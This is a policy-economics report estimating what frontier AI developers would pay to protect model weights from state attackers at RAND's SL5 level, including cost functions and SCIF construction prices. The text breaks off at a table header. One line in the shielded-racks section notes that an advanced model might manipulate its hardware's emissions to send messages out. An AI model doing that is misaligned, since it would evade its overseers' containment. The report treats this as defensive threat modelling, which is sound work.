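# Fixed and scale-dependent costs of protecting frontier AI model weights from state attackers

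## What is state-proof security, and what makes one of its costs fixed?

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it acquires in training. They hold the model's abilities and are stored in files that anyone with sufficient access can copy. State-proof security means protection that could plausibly defeat most of the highest-priority attempts by the most capable states to steal those files. On the public evidence, the companies that train the most capable ("frontier") models do not have it. Whether they could afford it, and whether large developers could do so more easily than small ones, depends on how the cost changes as a developer grows. Part of the cost is the same for every developer, and the rest rises with staff, computing power or the number of secure buildings.

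### What a thief gains

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the non-profit US research organisation RAND, concentrates on weights because they embody the computing power, training data and improvements in method that make a frontier model hard to produce. Someone rebuilding the model from scratch would need all of these, but a thief with the weights needs only enough computing power to run the model and its architecture, the layout into which the weights fit. RAND adds that a thief might work out the architecture from the structure of the weights.

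A thief who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it, which is large. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models, and an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). At that rate, the cost of training GPT-4 would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens (this report's calculation, not RAND's). These prices are old, but the thief avoids the training cost whatever current prices are.

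*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a stolen research idea, unlike stolen weights, is useful only to a thief who has the chips, data and engineers to train a model with it, though the idea can then improve every later model too. Stolen weights are useful at once, because the thief can run the model, or train it further for his own purposes, without doing any research. The developer also cannot take the weights back. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

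Frontier weights take up terabytes, which makes them harder to smuggle out unnoticed than a page of notes. But a commercial developer cannot lock the only copy in a vault, because customers expect to use the model over the internet at any hour.

### Five attackers and five levels

RAND sorts attackers by the resources behind a single operation, and calls the five classes operational capacities, OC1 to OC5. Each class has a ceiling, and includes anything roughly comparable to it or weaker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions, which come down to this:

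| Class | People | Time | Budget, up to | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One, with limited professional skill | Days | $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One, broadly capable | Weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; the insider starts with access |
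| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access that took decades to develop |

From OC4 to OC5, the number of people rises tenfold and the budget a hundredfold, so the budget per person rises from $100,000 to $1 million. RAND's upper two classes include many people who are not hackers, such as specialists in recruiting human sources and in physical operations, so a developer cannot defend against them with better software alone.

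Each security level takes its meaning from the attacker class with the same number. SL1 should stop amateurs and SL2 most professional opportunists. RAND defines the upper three as follows:

- SL3 is "a system that can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats".
- SL4 is a system that "can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions".
- SL5 is protection that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations", where the attackers are the most capable institutions in the world (OC5).

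The assurance gets weaker at higher security levels. "Likely" becomes "plausibly", and from SL4 on the claim covers only "most" operations. This matters because a state can try repeatedly. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year across all their targets. If, for illustration, a system has a 90% chance of stopping each such operation, and a state makes ten independent attempts on one developer, the chance that all ten fail is only about 35%. Even SL5 therefore falls well short of immunity, and "state-proof" is used here only as a convenient label.

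The definitions describe an outcome, which a developer pursues through a set of security measures. RAND drew up a benchmark list of measures for each level with the help of 32 expert interviews. Each list includes the measures from the levels below it. The lists include two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. At SL5, the weights are also kept on a completely isolated network, except where the model serves users. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community.

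The experts agreed on the lower benchmarks but disagreed sharply about the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Most SL5 spending is wasted if the first group is right, and it buys very little protection if the second is. Any estimate of SL5's cost is therefore the cost of one disputed list of measures.

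### The adversary in the draft standard

The most detailed attempt to turn SL5 into requirements comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 that draws on engineers from AI developers, government security specialists and data-centre operators. It wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. Its first preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), uses RAND's definition of the most capable attacker more or less unchanged. That attacker is an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

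The draft's main case is a developer close to automating its own AI research, whose models are then worth more for internal work than for sale to customers. A rival state would have strong reasons to acquire such a model, or to stop anyone else from having it. The draft therefore covers not only weights but also research, software, incoming data (which an attacker could poison) and the model's outputs (which an attacker could use to train an imitation). Which building rules apply depends on whether the developer fears only the theft of weights and cryptographic keys or sabotage as well. Two estimates of "the cost of SL5" could thus differ a good deal simply because they cover the protection of different things.

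The $1 billion is a ceiling on the attacker's spending for one operation, on top of infrastructure and access that the state already has. It doesn't measure what the defender must spend. RAND warns against judging a system's security by the full price of breaking it, since a state that has already developed its tools pays far less for one more attack. For example, finding a flaw in widely used software is a fixed cost, and each further use may add little expense, though it risks revealing the flaw. The state can spread the cost of finding the flaw over every target that runs the software, whereas a developer working alone can spread the cost of a defence only over its own operations, which are small for a small developer. This point about developers is an inference from RAND's point about attackers, but most of what follows about developer size depends on it.

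### Where developers stand

The only recent public rating of companies is second-hand. According to a Reuters dispatch in Daily Sabah, a Turkish newspaper, the Financial Times cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter in reporting that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3 on RAND's scale. Reuters could not verify the claim, and neither company immediately responded to a request for comment.

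Even if the sources are sound, the SL3 rating is somebody's judgement and not the result of a standard test, because RAND offers its benchmarks as a rough yardstick rather than a compliance regime. If the judgement is about right, these two developers can hope to stop criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees, but not the routine operations of a capable intelligence agency. They would be two levels short of SL5, and RAND expects cost and effort to rise significantly with each level.

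### Three kinds of cost

An OC5 operation is the same size whoever the target is. A developer with 300 employees would face a thousand specialists, as would one with 10,000, provided that both hold a model good enough for a state to target. Some defences have to match the attacker regardless of the developer's size, so their costs are fixed. Other defences have to cover every door, chip and employee, so their costs grow with the developer.

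A school trip illustrates the three kinds of cost that matter here. The risk assessment is a fixed cost, because the school needs only one whether twenty pupils go or two hundred. Coach hire is a step cost, which stays flat over a range and then jumps. A fifty-seat coach costs the same for ten pupils as for fifty, but a fifty-first pupil needs a second coach. Museum tickets are a scale-dependent cost, because every pupil needs one.

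For an AI developer, a fixed cost is one that does not change with its staff, its computing power or its number of sites. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to press chip makers for security features while the chips are still being designed, and that effort should be much the same whether the developer later orders ten thousand chips or a million. They confine each weight enclave, the innermost isolated zone where systems may handle the weights directly, to a single facility. A developer that outgrows the building must secure another one, which makes this a step cost. For the most sensitive posts, their vetting includes interviews with the employee and with referees, so each additional person in such a post adds to the cost. The draft groups its measures by type of control, not by how their costs behave, so the sorting here is an inference. Some measures are hard to sort. For example,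 RAND wants the security team's capacity to rise from one security level to the next, and the cost of that team may be partly fixed and partly tied to the size of the company.

How often a developer pays is a separate matter from what makes the cost grow. Both distinctions apply to every item:

| | Paid once | Paid every year |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Designing and validating a secure data-centre layout | Searching for unknown flaws in the software that every site runs |
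| Step | Building and shielding a second site | Guarding that site |
| Scale-dependent | Vetting a new employee | Monitoring that employee's access |

As the table shows, a one-off cost is not always a fixed cost. Building a site is a one-off expense, but a developer that needs ten sites pays it ten times. The one-off costs that are also fixed are mainly the engineering costs of designing and validating something that can then be copied. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is an example of such work. It proposes an architecture for purpose-built SL5 facilities that run trained models. Whoever completes a design of this kind can reuse it for later buildings, but still has to pay to construct each one.

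To add one-off and yearly costs together, a developer has to convert the first into the second. The simplest way is to divide. If something costs K and stays in use for n years, its yearly share is K/n. Money tied up for years has a price of its own, and with a yearly interest rate r the level payment that covers both cost and interest is

K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n),

which is always somewhat more than K/n. The number of years often matters more than the interest rate. Walls may serve for decades, while a security design made for one generation of chips may need replacing with the next, so an item with a modest price and a short life can weigh more on the yearly bill than an expensive one that lasts.

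### The cost function

With everything on a yearly footing, a simple formula holds the pieces together:

S = F + gN + hH + cT

S is the developer's yearly security cost. F is the fixed part, including the yearly share of one-off engineering. N is the number of secure sites, and g is the yearly cost of each. N must be a whole number, so it accounts for step costs. H is headcount, and h is the yearly security cost per employee. T is training spend, the developer's yearly spending on computing for training and research. c is the security cost per dollar of that computing, for instance for protective hardware on every rack.

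The security cost ratio is S/T, the yearly security cost per dollar of training spend. Dividing every term by T gives

S/T = F/T + gN/T + hH/T + c

The first term, F/T, always falls as a developer grows, because F is fixed while training spend, T, rises. Doubling T halves F/T, but each further doubling lowers the ratio by less. The last term, c, stays constant. If every dollar of chips requires c dollars of protection, a developer a hundred times larger pays a hundred times as much for it, so the share is unchanged. The ratio therefore cannot drop below c, however large the developer is.

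The site term depends on Q, the amount of yearly training spend, in dollars, that one site can hold. Until the first site is full, N equals 1 and the cost of the site behaves exactly like a fixed cost, so the ratio falls as training spend grows. One dollar beyond Q, the developer needs a second site, and the site cost per dollar of training doubles. It then falls again until the second site is full. The jumps shrink as the number of sites grows (just beyond the tenth full site, the increase is only a tenth), and the site term settles close to g/Q. Growth therefore lowers the site cost per dollar mostly while the developer is filling its first site. A developer that has just opened its second site can have a higher ratio than a smaller competitor with one full site.

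Headcount changes more smoothly, and hH/T falls only if headcount grows more slowly than training spend. If training spend rises tenfold while headcount doubles, hH/T drops to a fifth of what it was. If both grow at the same rate, it doesn't change, and it could even rise if a developer's headcount grew faster than its training spend.

S/T falls whenever the next dollar of training adds less to security costs than the average dollar before it did. A large F makes this more likely, because F raises the average but doesn't change what the next dollar adds.

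The straight-line form is an assumption and may not hold. Large buyers may get discounts, which would lower c as T grows, and large organisations may need more oversight per person, which would raise h. S also leaves out lost productivity, such as the time a researcher spends waiting for approval to run an experiment. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the strictest measures to reshape how organisations work, and among RAND's experts, the SL4 and SL5 measures that greatly reduce productivity and collaboration were the most controversial.

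A developer may not have to pay all of F. If several developers shared one validated design, or a government paid for it, each would pay only part of the cost. Small developers would save the most per dollar of training spend, since F/T is largest for them.

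## What has been published about the price of SL5?

Estimating the cost function requires prices, and the public documents on SL5 contain very few. The most concrete figure is "tens of billions" of dollars for a group of government-owned facilities, given without a calculation. Other writers call SL5 very costly or describe the effort in years of work. These descriptions are not enough to calculate the annual cost for a particular developer.

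### RAND's list without prices

The SL5 measures come from RAND's 2024 report and have no prices attached because of the method RAND used. RAND interviewed 32 people: 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies, six information security specialists from government and six from industry, four independent AI experts, and two specialists in insider threats. It asked them about attacks, defences and priorities, including what they would most advocate given the security benefits and the costs, such as harm to productivity. In the questions it lists, RAND did not ask for an amount.

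RAND also did not formally consider cost when assigning measures to levels. It listed 38 ways of attacking a developer to get its weights. Experts then helped to score, from 1 to 5, how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method against an average technology company. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%. RAND put defences against each method in the list for the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1. Eight of the 38 methods were probably beyond OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so defences against those eight belong only in the top two lists. RAND adjusted the lists in further rounds with the experts, partly to add redundancy. Because the measures are sorted by what attackers can do, the same list may include both a cheap office rule and a very expensive building.

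The dollar figures in RAND's main chapters mostly concern attackers. A $180 USB cable can give its owner full remote control of a device. The US Department of Defense set aside at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and North Korea allegedly spends between $400 million and $800 million. The nearest thing to a price for defenders is a requirement in the SL4 appendix, which SL5 inherits, that a "nonnegligible portion" of the annual budget go to information security. For a developer with an illustrative budget of $5 billion, that could mean $100 million (2%) or $1 billion (20%).

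Expressing the cost as a percentage would also be misleading for anyone studying the effect of developer size. If every developer had to spend the same share of its budget, security would by definition cost each of them the same per dollar of budget, whatever the measures actually cost. RAND does not fix a share, so its wording is not evidence for or against economies of scale.

The SL5 appendix gives no dollar total, but it does give physical quantities, such as a limit of 50 gigabytes a month on data leaving the isolated network, and an estimator could price some of what these require. Other items cannot be priced because the product does not exist. RAND lets developers store weights at SL5 either on the isolated network or in a specialised device modelled on hardware security modules, the tamper-resistant boxes that guard cryptographic keys. The device would run the model and return its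 answers, but could never output the weights. RAND knew of no such device in 2024, and left open how it would copy weights to other devices or synchronise many chips during training. Developers would need a large number of these devices to serve customers. Until somebody designs one, any figures for the one-off engineering cost and the price per device are guesses.

This gap helps explain why RAND judged SL5 to be out of reach in 2024. RAND says it avoided measures that would need novel research, so most of what it found missing was development work. It based its remark that cost and effort "rise significantly" from level to level on a reading of the lists, not on measurement. Cost and effort almost certainly do rise, because each list adds to the one below it, but RAND does not indicate by how much.

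### Months for SL3, years for SL5

The timetables for SL3 and SL5 provide a little more information. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls, or individual security requirements, against 31 methods of attack. RAND designed them so that a developer could introduce them step by step within six to twelve months. It adapted them from SP 800-53, a general catalogue of controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which Thiergart and colleagues also use for their SL5 draft. Their target is 2028 or 2029, and their first version concentrates on measures that a developer must plan years ahead, such as construction, hardware procurement and building up the organisation's own capabilities.

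The draft is an overlay, setting out what SL5 adds to existing requirements or changes in them. Developers would also need most of the controls in current high-security standards, and Thiergart and colleagues leave the detailed mapping to later versions. Pricing every line of the draft would therefore give only part of the total cost, and the rest could be large. Guards, for example, can start work within weeks but must be paid every year. The number of controls is also a poor guide to cost, since one control may be a password rule and another a shielded room.

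A developer has to pay for items with long lead times well before they protect anything, which adds interest costs. If, for illustration, it spends $100 million on a secure building three years before it needs it, the interest at 8% a year comes to about $26 million. The developer also has to commit before it knows whether its models will ever need SL5.

Starting late can make SL5 more expensive. AI Lab Watch, a newsletter that follows AI companies' safety policies, describes reaching SL5 in less than a couple of years as "likely prohibitively expensive", though its author admits to not knowing the details and relays impressions from conversations with security people. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, for which the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) drew on 21 experts, reports that building security into data centres from the start is simpler and more cost-effective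 than retrofitting it, and is sometimes the only option. Data-centre companies plan to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so each year of delay adds buildings that would need conversion.

A project's lead time does not show how much it will cost. A thousand people working for one year cost twenty times as much as ten people working for five. Chip makers may take years to add a security feature, but the AI developer's share of the work could be a handful of engineers attending design meetings. The published timetables also differ. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the research and development for SL5 at up to five years and "massive investment" of unstated size. RAND said in 2024 only that some of the work might take years.

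The SL5 Task Force's aim complicates the price further, because it wants developers to have the option of SL5 without necessarily using it. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the target for switching SL5 on is three to six months after a decision to do so. (The March 2026 draft gives six.) There are then two costs. A developer pays O to keep the option open, and a further A if it activates SL5. If it thinks that it will do so with probability p, its expected cost is

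O + pA.

Suppose, for illustration, that O is $300 million, A is $2 billion and p is 25%. The option alone costs $300 million, the expected cost is $800 million, and a developer that activates SL5 pays $2.3 billion. Someone could honestly give any of the three as "the cost of SL5".

### Whose billions?

The "tens of billions" figure comes from *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal by Sella Nevo, the first-named author of RAND's 2024 report. It appears in a collection from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme in which government departments would start with a feasibility study and then build small pilot sites that run models but do not pretrain them. Full-scale SL5 facilities would follow, and this last stage would require tens of billions in funding. The government would own the facilities and operate them through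 partnerships with private companies, much as the US Department of Energy does with its national laboratories.

Nevo does not say how many facilities the money would buy, how large they would be, or whether it includes the chips. The chips matter most, because a large AI data centre is expensive even with ordinary security. Of a $30 billion total, the added security would account for about $2.7 billion if it made a facility 10% more expensive than an ordinary one, and $10 billion if it made it 50% more expensive. Both percentages are illustrative, and Nevo's figure is consistent with either. The figure is the price of a public programme, so dividing it by the number of frontier developers would not give any developer's security cost.

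Nevo wants US agencies to fund work on secure hardware, automated checking of software and much else, and IAPS wants DARPA, the US defence research agency, to appoint two new programme managers for AI hardware and supply-chain security. Neither Nevo's essay nor the IAPS executive summary gives a budget for this research. Such a budget would also differ from a developer's costs, because public research would mainly reduce F, and each developer would still have to pay for its own buildings, staff and protected chips.

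Nevo argues for public funding partly because the market will not supply enough security, since a company bears only part of the harm from a theft and falls behind its competitors if it alone spends heavily on security. If that is right, it also helps explain why so few prices have been published. Public evidence suggests that nobody has bought SL5 yet, so there are no invoices to estimate its cost from.

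The largest cost of SL5 may be lost productivity and revenue rather than spending on security. AI Lab Watch believes SL5 would be "very costly, especially because it would slow development". Thiergart (2025), the Task Force's co-lead, warned in her talk *Security* of "prohibitive productivity costs" from extreme compartmentalisation, under which each employee sees only a small part of the work. She also listed as an open question whether a developer could keep running models for users under SL5. To illustrate, again with assumed numbers, if a developer spends $10 billion a year on training and its researchers get 10% less out of it because of delays and restrictions, it loses the equivalent of $1 billion a year, perhaps more than it pays its guards and security engineers. A developer that had to stop selling access to its best model would also lose that revenue.

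The table sets the published statements side by side. The column for what they count shows who would bear each cost.

| Source | Date | Level | What is counted | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | 2024 | SL4 | Developer: yearly information security spending | A "nonnegligible portion" of the annual budget | Judgement, informed by interviews |
| RAND | 2024 | SL5 | Developer: the full list of measures | No dollar total | Judgement, informed by interviews |
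| Nevo | Undated | SL5 | Government: full-scale facilities | Tens of billions of dollars | No calculation shown |
| Nevo | Undated | Up to SL5 | Government: research and development | No amount | Policy proposal |
| IAPS | Undated | Protection from states, not tied to a level | Government: research; operators: early or late security work | No amount in the executive summary | Input from 21 experts |
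| Thiergart | 2025 | SL5 | Developer: productivity lost to compartmentalisation | "Prohibitive" | Speaker's assessment |
| Thiergart and colleagues | 2026 | SL5 | Developer: measures with long lead times | No amount in the introduction or architecture summary | Workshops and research |
| AI Lab Watch | Undated | SL5 | Developer: implementation and slower development | "Very costly" | Conversations with security people |
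| *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* | Undated | SL5 | Research and development, payer unspecified | "Massive investment" | No calculation shown |

These sources are less independent than they look in a table. Nevo also co-wrote RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights, whose first author, Asher Brass-Gershovich, co-wrote the IAPS report. Thiergart leads the Task Force and gave the talk. Three security executives whom RAND thanked for their contributions in 2024 (Vijay Bolina, Jason Clinton and Phil Venables) also appear in the acknowledgements of the SL5 draft. Few people know both frontier AI and state-level espionage, so some overlap is natural. But it means that when several of these documents conclude that SL5 will probably need government help, they represent fewer independent opinions than there are documents.

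### Would the measures work?

Even an exact price for RAND's list would not be the price of stopping a top-priority state operation, because some of RAND's experts thought SL3 would already do that and others thought nothing could. The experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2, differed over details at SL3, and were split over the higher levels. They also agreed much more closely on the feasibility scores for weak attackers than on those for strong ones. Opinions varied especially about side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from sources such as a machine's stray signals, and about how easily attackers can draw on large stocks of zero-days (software flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about). RAND describes its final scores as a centre of mass of opinion, not a true average, and most experts gave feedback on only a minority of the methods.

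Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. It is therefore hard to tell from public evidence whether such attacks are rare or well hidden.

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage rejects the pessimists' position. He thinks that protection is sometimes worth the effort and that weights are a good thing to protect. The pessimists' case, which he describes first, is serious. Attackers have enormous resources and many possible ways in, and they need only one to work. Stuxnet, the malware used against Iran's nuclear programme, reportedly cost around a billion dollars, which is also RAND's ceiling for an OC5 operation.

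The size of the weights is one reason to agree with him. Under RAND's limit of 50 gigabytes a month, a thief who captured the whole allowance would need 20 months to remove one terabyte. But RAND advises developers setting such limits to assume that the weights are effectively at least ten times smaller than the stored file, since a thief could use a compressed version or take only a part. That cuts the 20 months to two or less. The protection improves as models grow. However, RAND's experts disagreed even about this fairly simple kind of measure. Some thought that limiting output was extremely useful and would hardly disturb legitimate work, while others thought it was ineffective and would severely harm that work.

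Such disputes can greatly change the estimated price of reducing the risk of theft. Suppose, using invented figures throughout, that moving from SL3 to SL5 costs a developer $1 billion a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft from 50% to 10%. The developer then pays $25 million for each percentage point of reduction. An expert who thinks SL3 is nearly enough might instead expect a fall from 2% to 1%, and one who thinks nothing works might expect a fall from 95% to 94%. Under either estimate, a percentage point costs $1 billion, forty times as much.

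Averaging the experts' answers would not produce a better price. Stopping an OC5 operation costs what SL3 costs if SL3 is enough, but there is no price to average if no system can do it. A developer also cannot safely save money by buying only the most important measures, because RAND found less agreement about which those were than about which measures belonged in each list. Some experts insisted that a developer must limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, which others considered unnecessary or impossible.

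The list may still change. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether private vetting of staff can be good enough without government powers, and the answer affects what a developer pays for vetting. They also do not know whether anyone can reliably detect training data that an attacker has poisoned. Money may not be enough to solve that problem, since the draft calls for research breakthroughs. Finally, they are unsure whether encrypted long-distance links between weight enclaves can withstand attacks by a state. If not, developers would have to carry large amounts of data between sites on encrypted physical media. That could make it impractical to train one model at several sites, and so could determine how developers lay out their data centres.

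A price for protecting weights would not cover protecting the algorithmic insights behind them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways of stealing these insights and define five separate levels of protection for them. A developer must first secure its models at a suitable level and then add measures for the insights. It could reasonably choose different levels for the two, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights. Insights exist in conversations, documents and people's heads, so protecting them at the higher levels restricts daily work more broadly than protecting a file does. A developer that wanted level 5 for both would have to accept those restrictions in addition to paying for SL5.

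## What do secure sites cost as a developer adds more of them?

Official prices exist for buildings, one part of SL5, because the US government has long built rooms to protect its own secrets. Such a room is called a SCIF (Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility), and its rules come from a directive known as ICD 705. Thiergart and colleagues base their SL5 sites on a subset of those rules. The official prices are only a rough guide because they are for offices, not data centres. They suggest that most of the extra building cost grows with floor area, and that a developer saves only modestly by putting its computing on a few very large sites. The rule that confines each weight enclave to one facility could cost a large developer far more than the buildings do.

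### What makes each cost grow

Every machine on the SL5 network must be in a space built to SCIF standards, which Thiergart and colleagues call a Red Zone. Employees must also work in a Red Zone when they use the network, even at a remote office. Even a small developer with a data centre in Texas and researchers in San Francisco would therefore need at least two secure sites. The table covers the buildings and the links between them, but not secure chips or the time staff lose in secure rooms. The last column is an inference from how each measure works.

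| Requirement | What it involves | What the cost mainly follows |
|---|---|---|
| Outer security | Fences, building access controls, a force that responds to alarms | Sites |
| Controlled entrances | Vestibules with interlocking doors at every way in and out | Entrances, so mostly sites |
| SCIF construction | Unbroken walls, floor and ceiling, soundproofing, motion sensors | Floor area |
| TEMPEST protection | Shielding against stray radio signals, and conditioned power | Floor area, plus electrical load |
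| Shielded racks | A second shield around the racks in a weight enclave | Racks |
| Protected cabling | Hardened, alarmed conduit for traffic leaving a Red Zone | Number and length of links |
| Encryptors | Two in series, from different suppliers, between facilities | Links between sites |

Strategic Solutions Unlimited, a company that markets SCIF construction, counts more items as fixed for each site. It says the front door, access control, intrusion detection, design and construction oversight cost the same for a shipping container as for a massive building. A 900-square-foot facility therefore costs more than half as much as an 1,800-square-foot one. Treating these costs as fixed is plausible for small rooms, but a large data hall needs more motion sensors than a small one and involves more construction work to oversee.

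One wide, low building needs only slightly less shielding than several smaller ones with the same total floor area, because most of the shielding covers the floor and ceiling. In a square building 300 feet on each side and 20 feet high, the floor and ceiling make up 88% of the surface to be shielded. Splitting it into four separate buildings with the same total floor area would require only 12% more shielding.

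The racks in a weight enclave need their own enclosures, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billion-fold cut in power. Thiergart and colleagues want this second layer partly because an advanced model might manipulate its own hardware's emissions to send messages out. Assuming $50,000 per enclosure and 800 racks at a 100-megawatt site, the enclosures would cost $40 million. This cost would rise in proportion to the number of racks.

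The number of links can grow faster than the number of sites. If every site connects directly to every other, N sites need N(N − 1)/2 links, so two sites need one link but five need ten. A developer that routes everything through one hub needs only N − 1. Encryptors are probably cheap compared with a building, but protected cabling might not be. Thiergart and colleagues describe protected cabling as a measure for nearby connections in their architecture summary, but their facility requirements call for it on all weight-enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone. If the stricter wording applied between distant cities, a developer would need hundreds of kilometres of alarmed conduit.

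### The premium for a 90,000-square-foot building

The most usable official price model is USACE's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012), from the US Army Corps of Engineers. An estimator takes the cost per square foot of an ordinary military office and multiplies it by the sum of several factors. The result is the extra cost of making the space a SCIF, on top of the building itself. For a site in the United States, the construction factors are:

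- 0.6 for a secure area of up to 5,000 square feet, 0.4 for up to 50,000, and 0.3 above that;
- 1.0 if the space needs TEMPEST shielding, or 0.3 if it needs only soundproofing;
- 0.1 for labour.

A large shielded building therefore has a factor of 1.4, which means that the premium is larger than the price of the office.

The office price comes from *Programming Cost Estimates for Military Construction* (2026), a US Department of Defense (DoD) guide. Its worked example uses $503 per square foot for a 45,000-square-foot office at October 2021 prices, with a warning that the figure may not be current. For a building of 90,000 square feet (about 8,400 square metres), DoD's size factor is 0.942, and its inflation factor to October 2026 is 1.1062. Multiplying $503 by both factors gives about $524 per square foot, or $47 million for the ordinary office. The SCIF premium is 1.4 times that total,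 or $66 million.

The same calculation for other sizes gives:

| Secure floor area (sq ft) | Ordinary office, per sq ft | Factor | SCIF premium, per sq ft | Total premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,500 | $706 | 1.7 | $1,200 | $5.4 million |
| 22,500 | $603 | 1.5 | $905 | $20 million |
| 90,000 | $524 | 1.4 | $734 | $66 million |
| 450,000 | $512 | 1.4 | $717 | $323 million |

The premium per square foot falls by 39% between the smallest building and the 90,000-square-foot one, then changes little in larger buildings. Splitting 90,000 square feet equally among four sites raises the total by 23%, from $66 million to $81 million. The leveling-off in larger buildings may partly reflect the limits of the official tables, since USACE has no size band above 50,000 square feet and DoD's discount stops growing at about 137,000.

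As a rough check, the trade publication Area Development puts the average cost of a SCIF at $350 to $1,000 per square foot. For the finished 90,000-square-foot building, the method above gives $891 per square foot without shielding, which is within that range, and $1,258 with shielding, which is above it.

These sums leave out the people who watch the builders in case an attacker tries to plant a device before the walls are closed. USACE prices this labour separately. For a large shielded site in the United States, the factor is 0.9 where the technical threat is low or medium and 1.3 where it is highest. This adds $42–61 million, which brings the total premium to $108–127 million. DoD's *SCIF/SAPF Planning, Design, and Construction* (2023) also requires SCIFs in the United States to be designed and built by US companies using US citizens or other "US persons", unless the accrediting official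 approves safeguards for using others.

Secure sites cost more to build abroad. At the highest threat rating, USACE's factors for construction and security labour total 2.7 in the United States, 4.1 in a friendly country where suitable security staff live nearby, and 5.1 in an unfriendly country where they do not. If the office price stayed the same, moving the example building to the friendly country would raise the premium from $127 million to $193 million. Many AI data centres could face these higher costs, since IAPS expects energy and permitting constraints to push them outside the West.

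The estimate is more likely to be too low than too high. DoD's *Facilities Pricing Guide* (2026) excludes the installation of intrusion detection, electronic security systems and cybersecurity from its office prices. USACE's model formally expired in 2014. According to Area Development, US intelligence officials were updating the rules behind it, ICD 705, in 2025 and planned to include more protection against stray signals. Defence contractors generally have four to five years to comply, so specialist builders may be busy during the years when the SL5 Task Force wants AI developers to be ready.

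### From an office to a data centre

A data centre costs far more per square foot than an office because it is full of electrical and cooling equipment. Suppose, for illustration, that a 100-megawatt data centre covers 450,000 square feet and costs $12 million per megawatt without its chips, or $1.2 billion in all. The office method then gives a premium of $323 million, or 27%. Applying the factor of 1.4 to the data centre's own cost would give a premium of $1.7 billion, about five times as much.

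The lower figure is the better starting point. USACE tells estimators to use the office price even when the SCIF is part of another kind of building, and expensive chillers don't make a building's walls cost more. A data hall may also need less soundproofing than an office, since few people hold sensitive conversations in it. The developer might save more by securing only part of the building. If only 90,000 of the 450,000 square feet had to be a Red Zone, the premium would fall to $66 million.

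Other features of a data centre raise the cost. Every power cable and cooling pipe that enters the Red Zone has to pass through the shield without leaving a gap for signals, and a data centre needs many more of them than an office does. The equipment that conditions the power must also handle a hundred megawatts, and its cost depends on electrical load, which an office price per square foot doesn't reflect. DoD cautions that its unit costs may not suit facilities with unique requirements.

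A novel design makes costs more uncertain. DoD's estimators add an allowance for unknowns of 5% when they repeat a standard design with routine technology, and 30% for a unique design with extremely complex or innovative technology. On a premium of $323 million, that is $16 million or $97 million. A developer that builds the same secure data centre several times could move from the higher allowance towards the lower one, which would reduce the budget for later sites but not necessarily their final cost.

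No official US standard yet settles the physical design of secure sites. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) concludes that, outside classified settings, data-centre standards rarely recommend sufficient control of stray signals. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, covers the computing environment but leaves the building and its perimeter to a separate initiative.

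### Guards, and the cost per megawatt

A guard post staffed around the clock needs 24 × 365 = 8,760 hours of work a year. If each guard works 1,800 hours a year after leave and training, one post needs 4.87 people, or about five.

Two of the SL5 requirements make it hard for distant sites to share staff. Under the SCIF rules that Thiergart and colleagues adopt, guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if protected material is outside approved containers, and within fifteen if it is locked inside them. A running data centre cannot be kept in such a container, so the five-minute limit probably applies, and each site needs a response force on site or next door. Red Zones also need two people with the highest level of vetting present at all times. If that means round the clock, each site needs about ten such people in addition to its guards.

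In this illustration, every site has four guard posts and two posts for these vetted staff, whatever its size. The six posts need about 29 people, who cost $4.4 million a year at $150,000 each. Each site also has the same $30 million of one-off costs, such as the control room and the security plan. Spread over 15 years without interest, these add $2 million a year, for a total of about $6.4 million a year per site. The construction premium is additional and is calculated as before, with 4,500 square feet per megawatt and without security labour during construction.

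| Layout | Site costs, per MW | Construction premium, per MW | Total, per MW | Yearly total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
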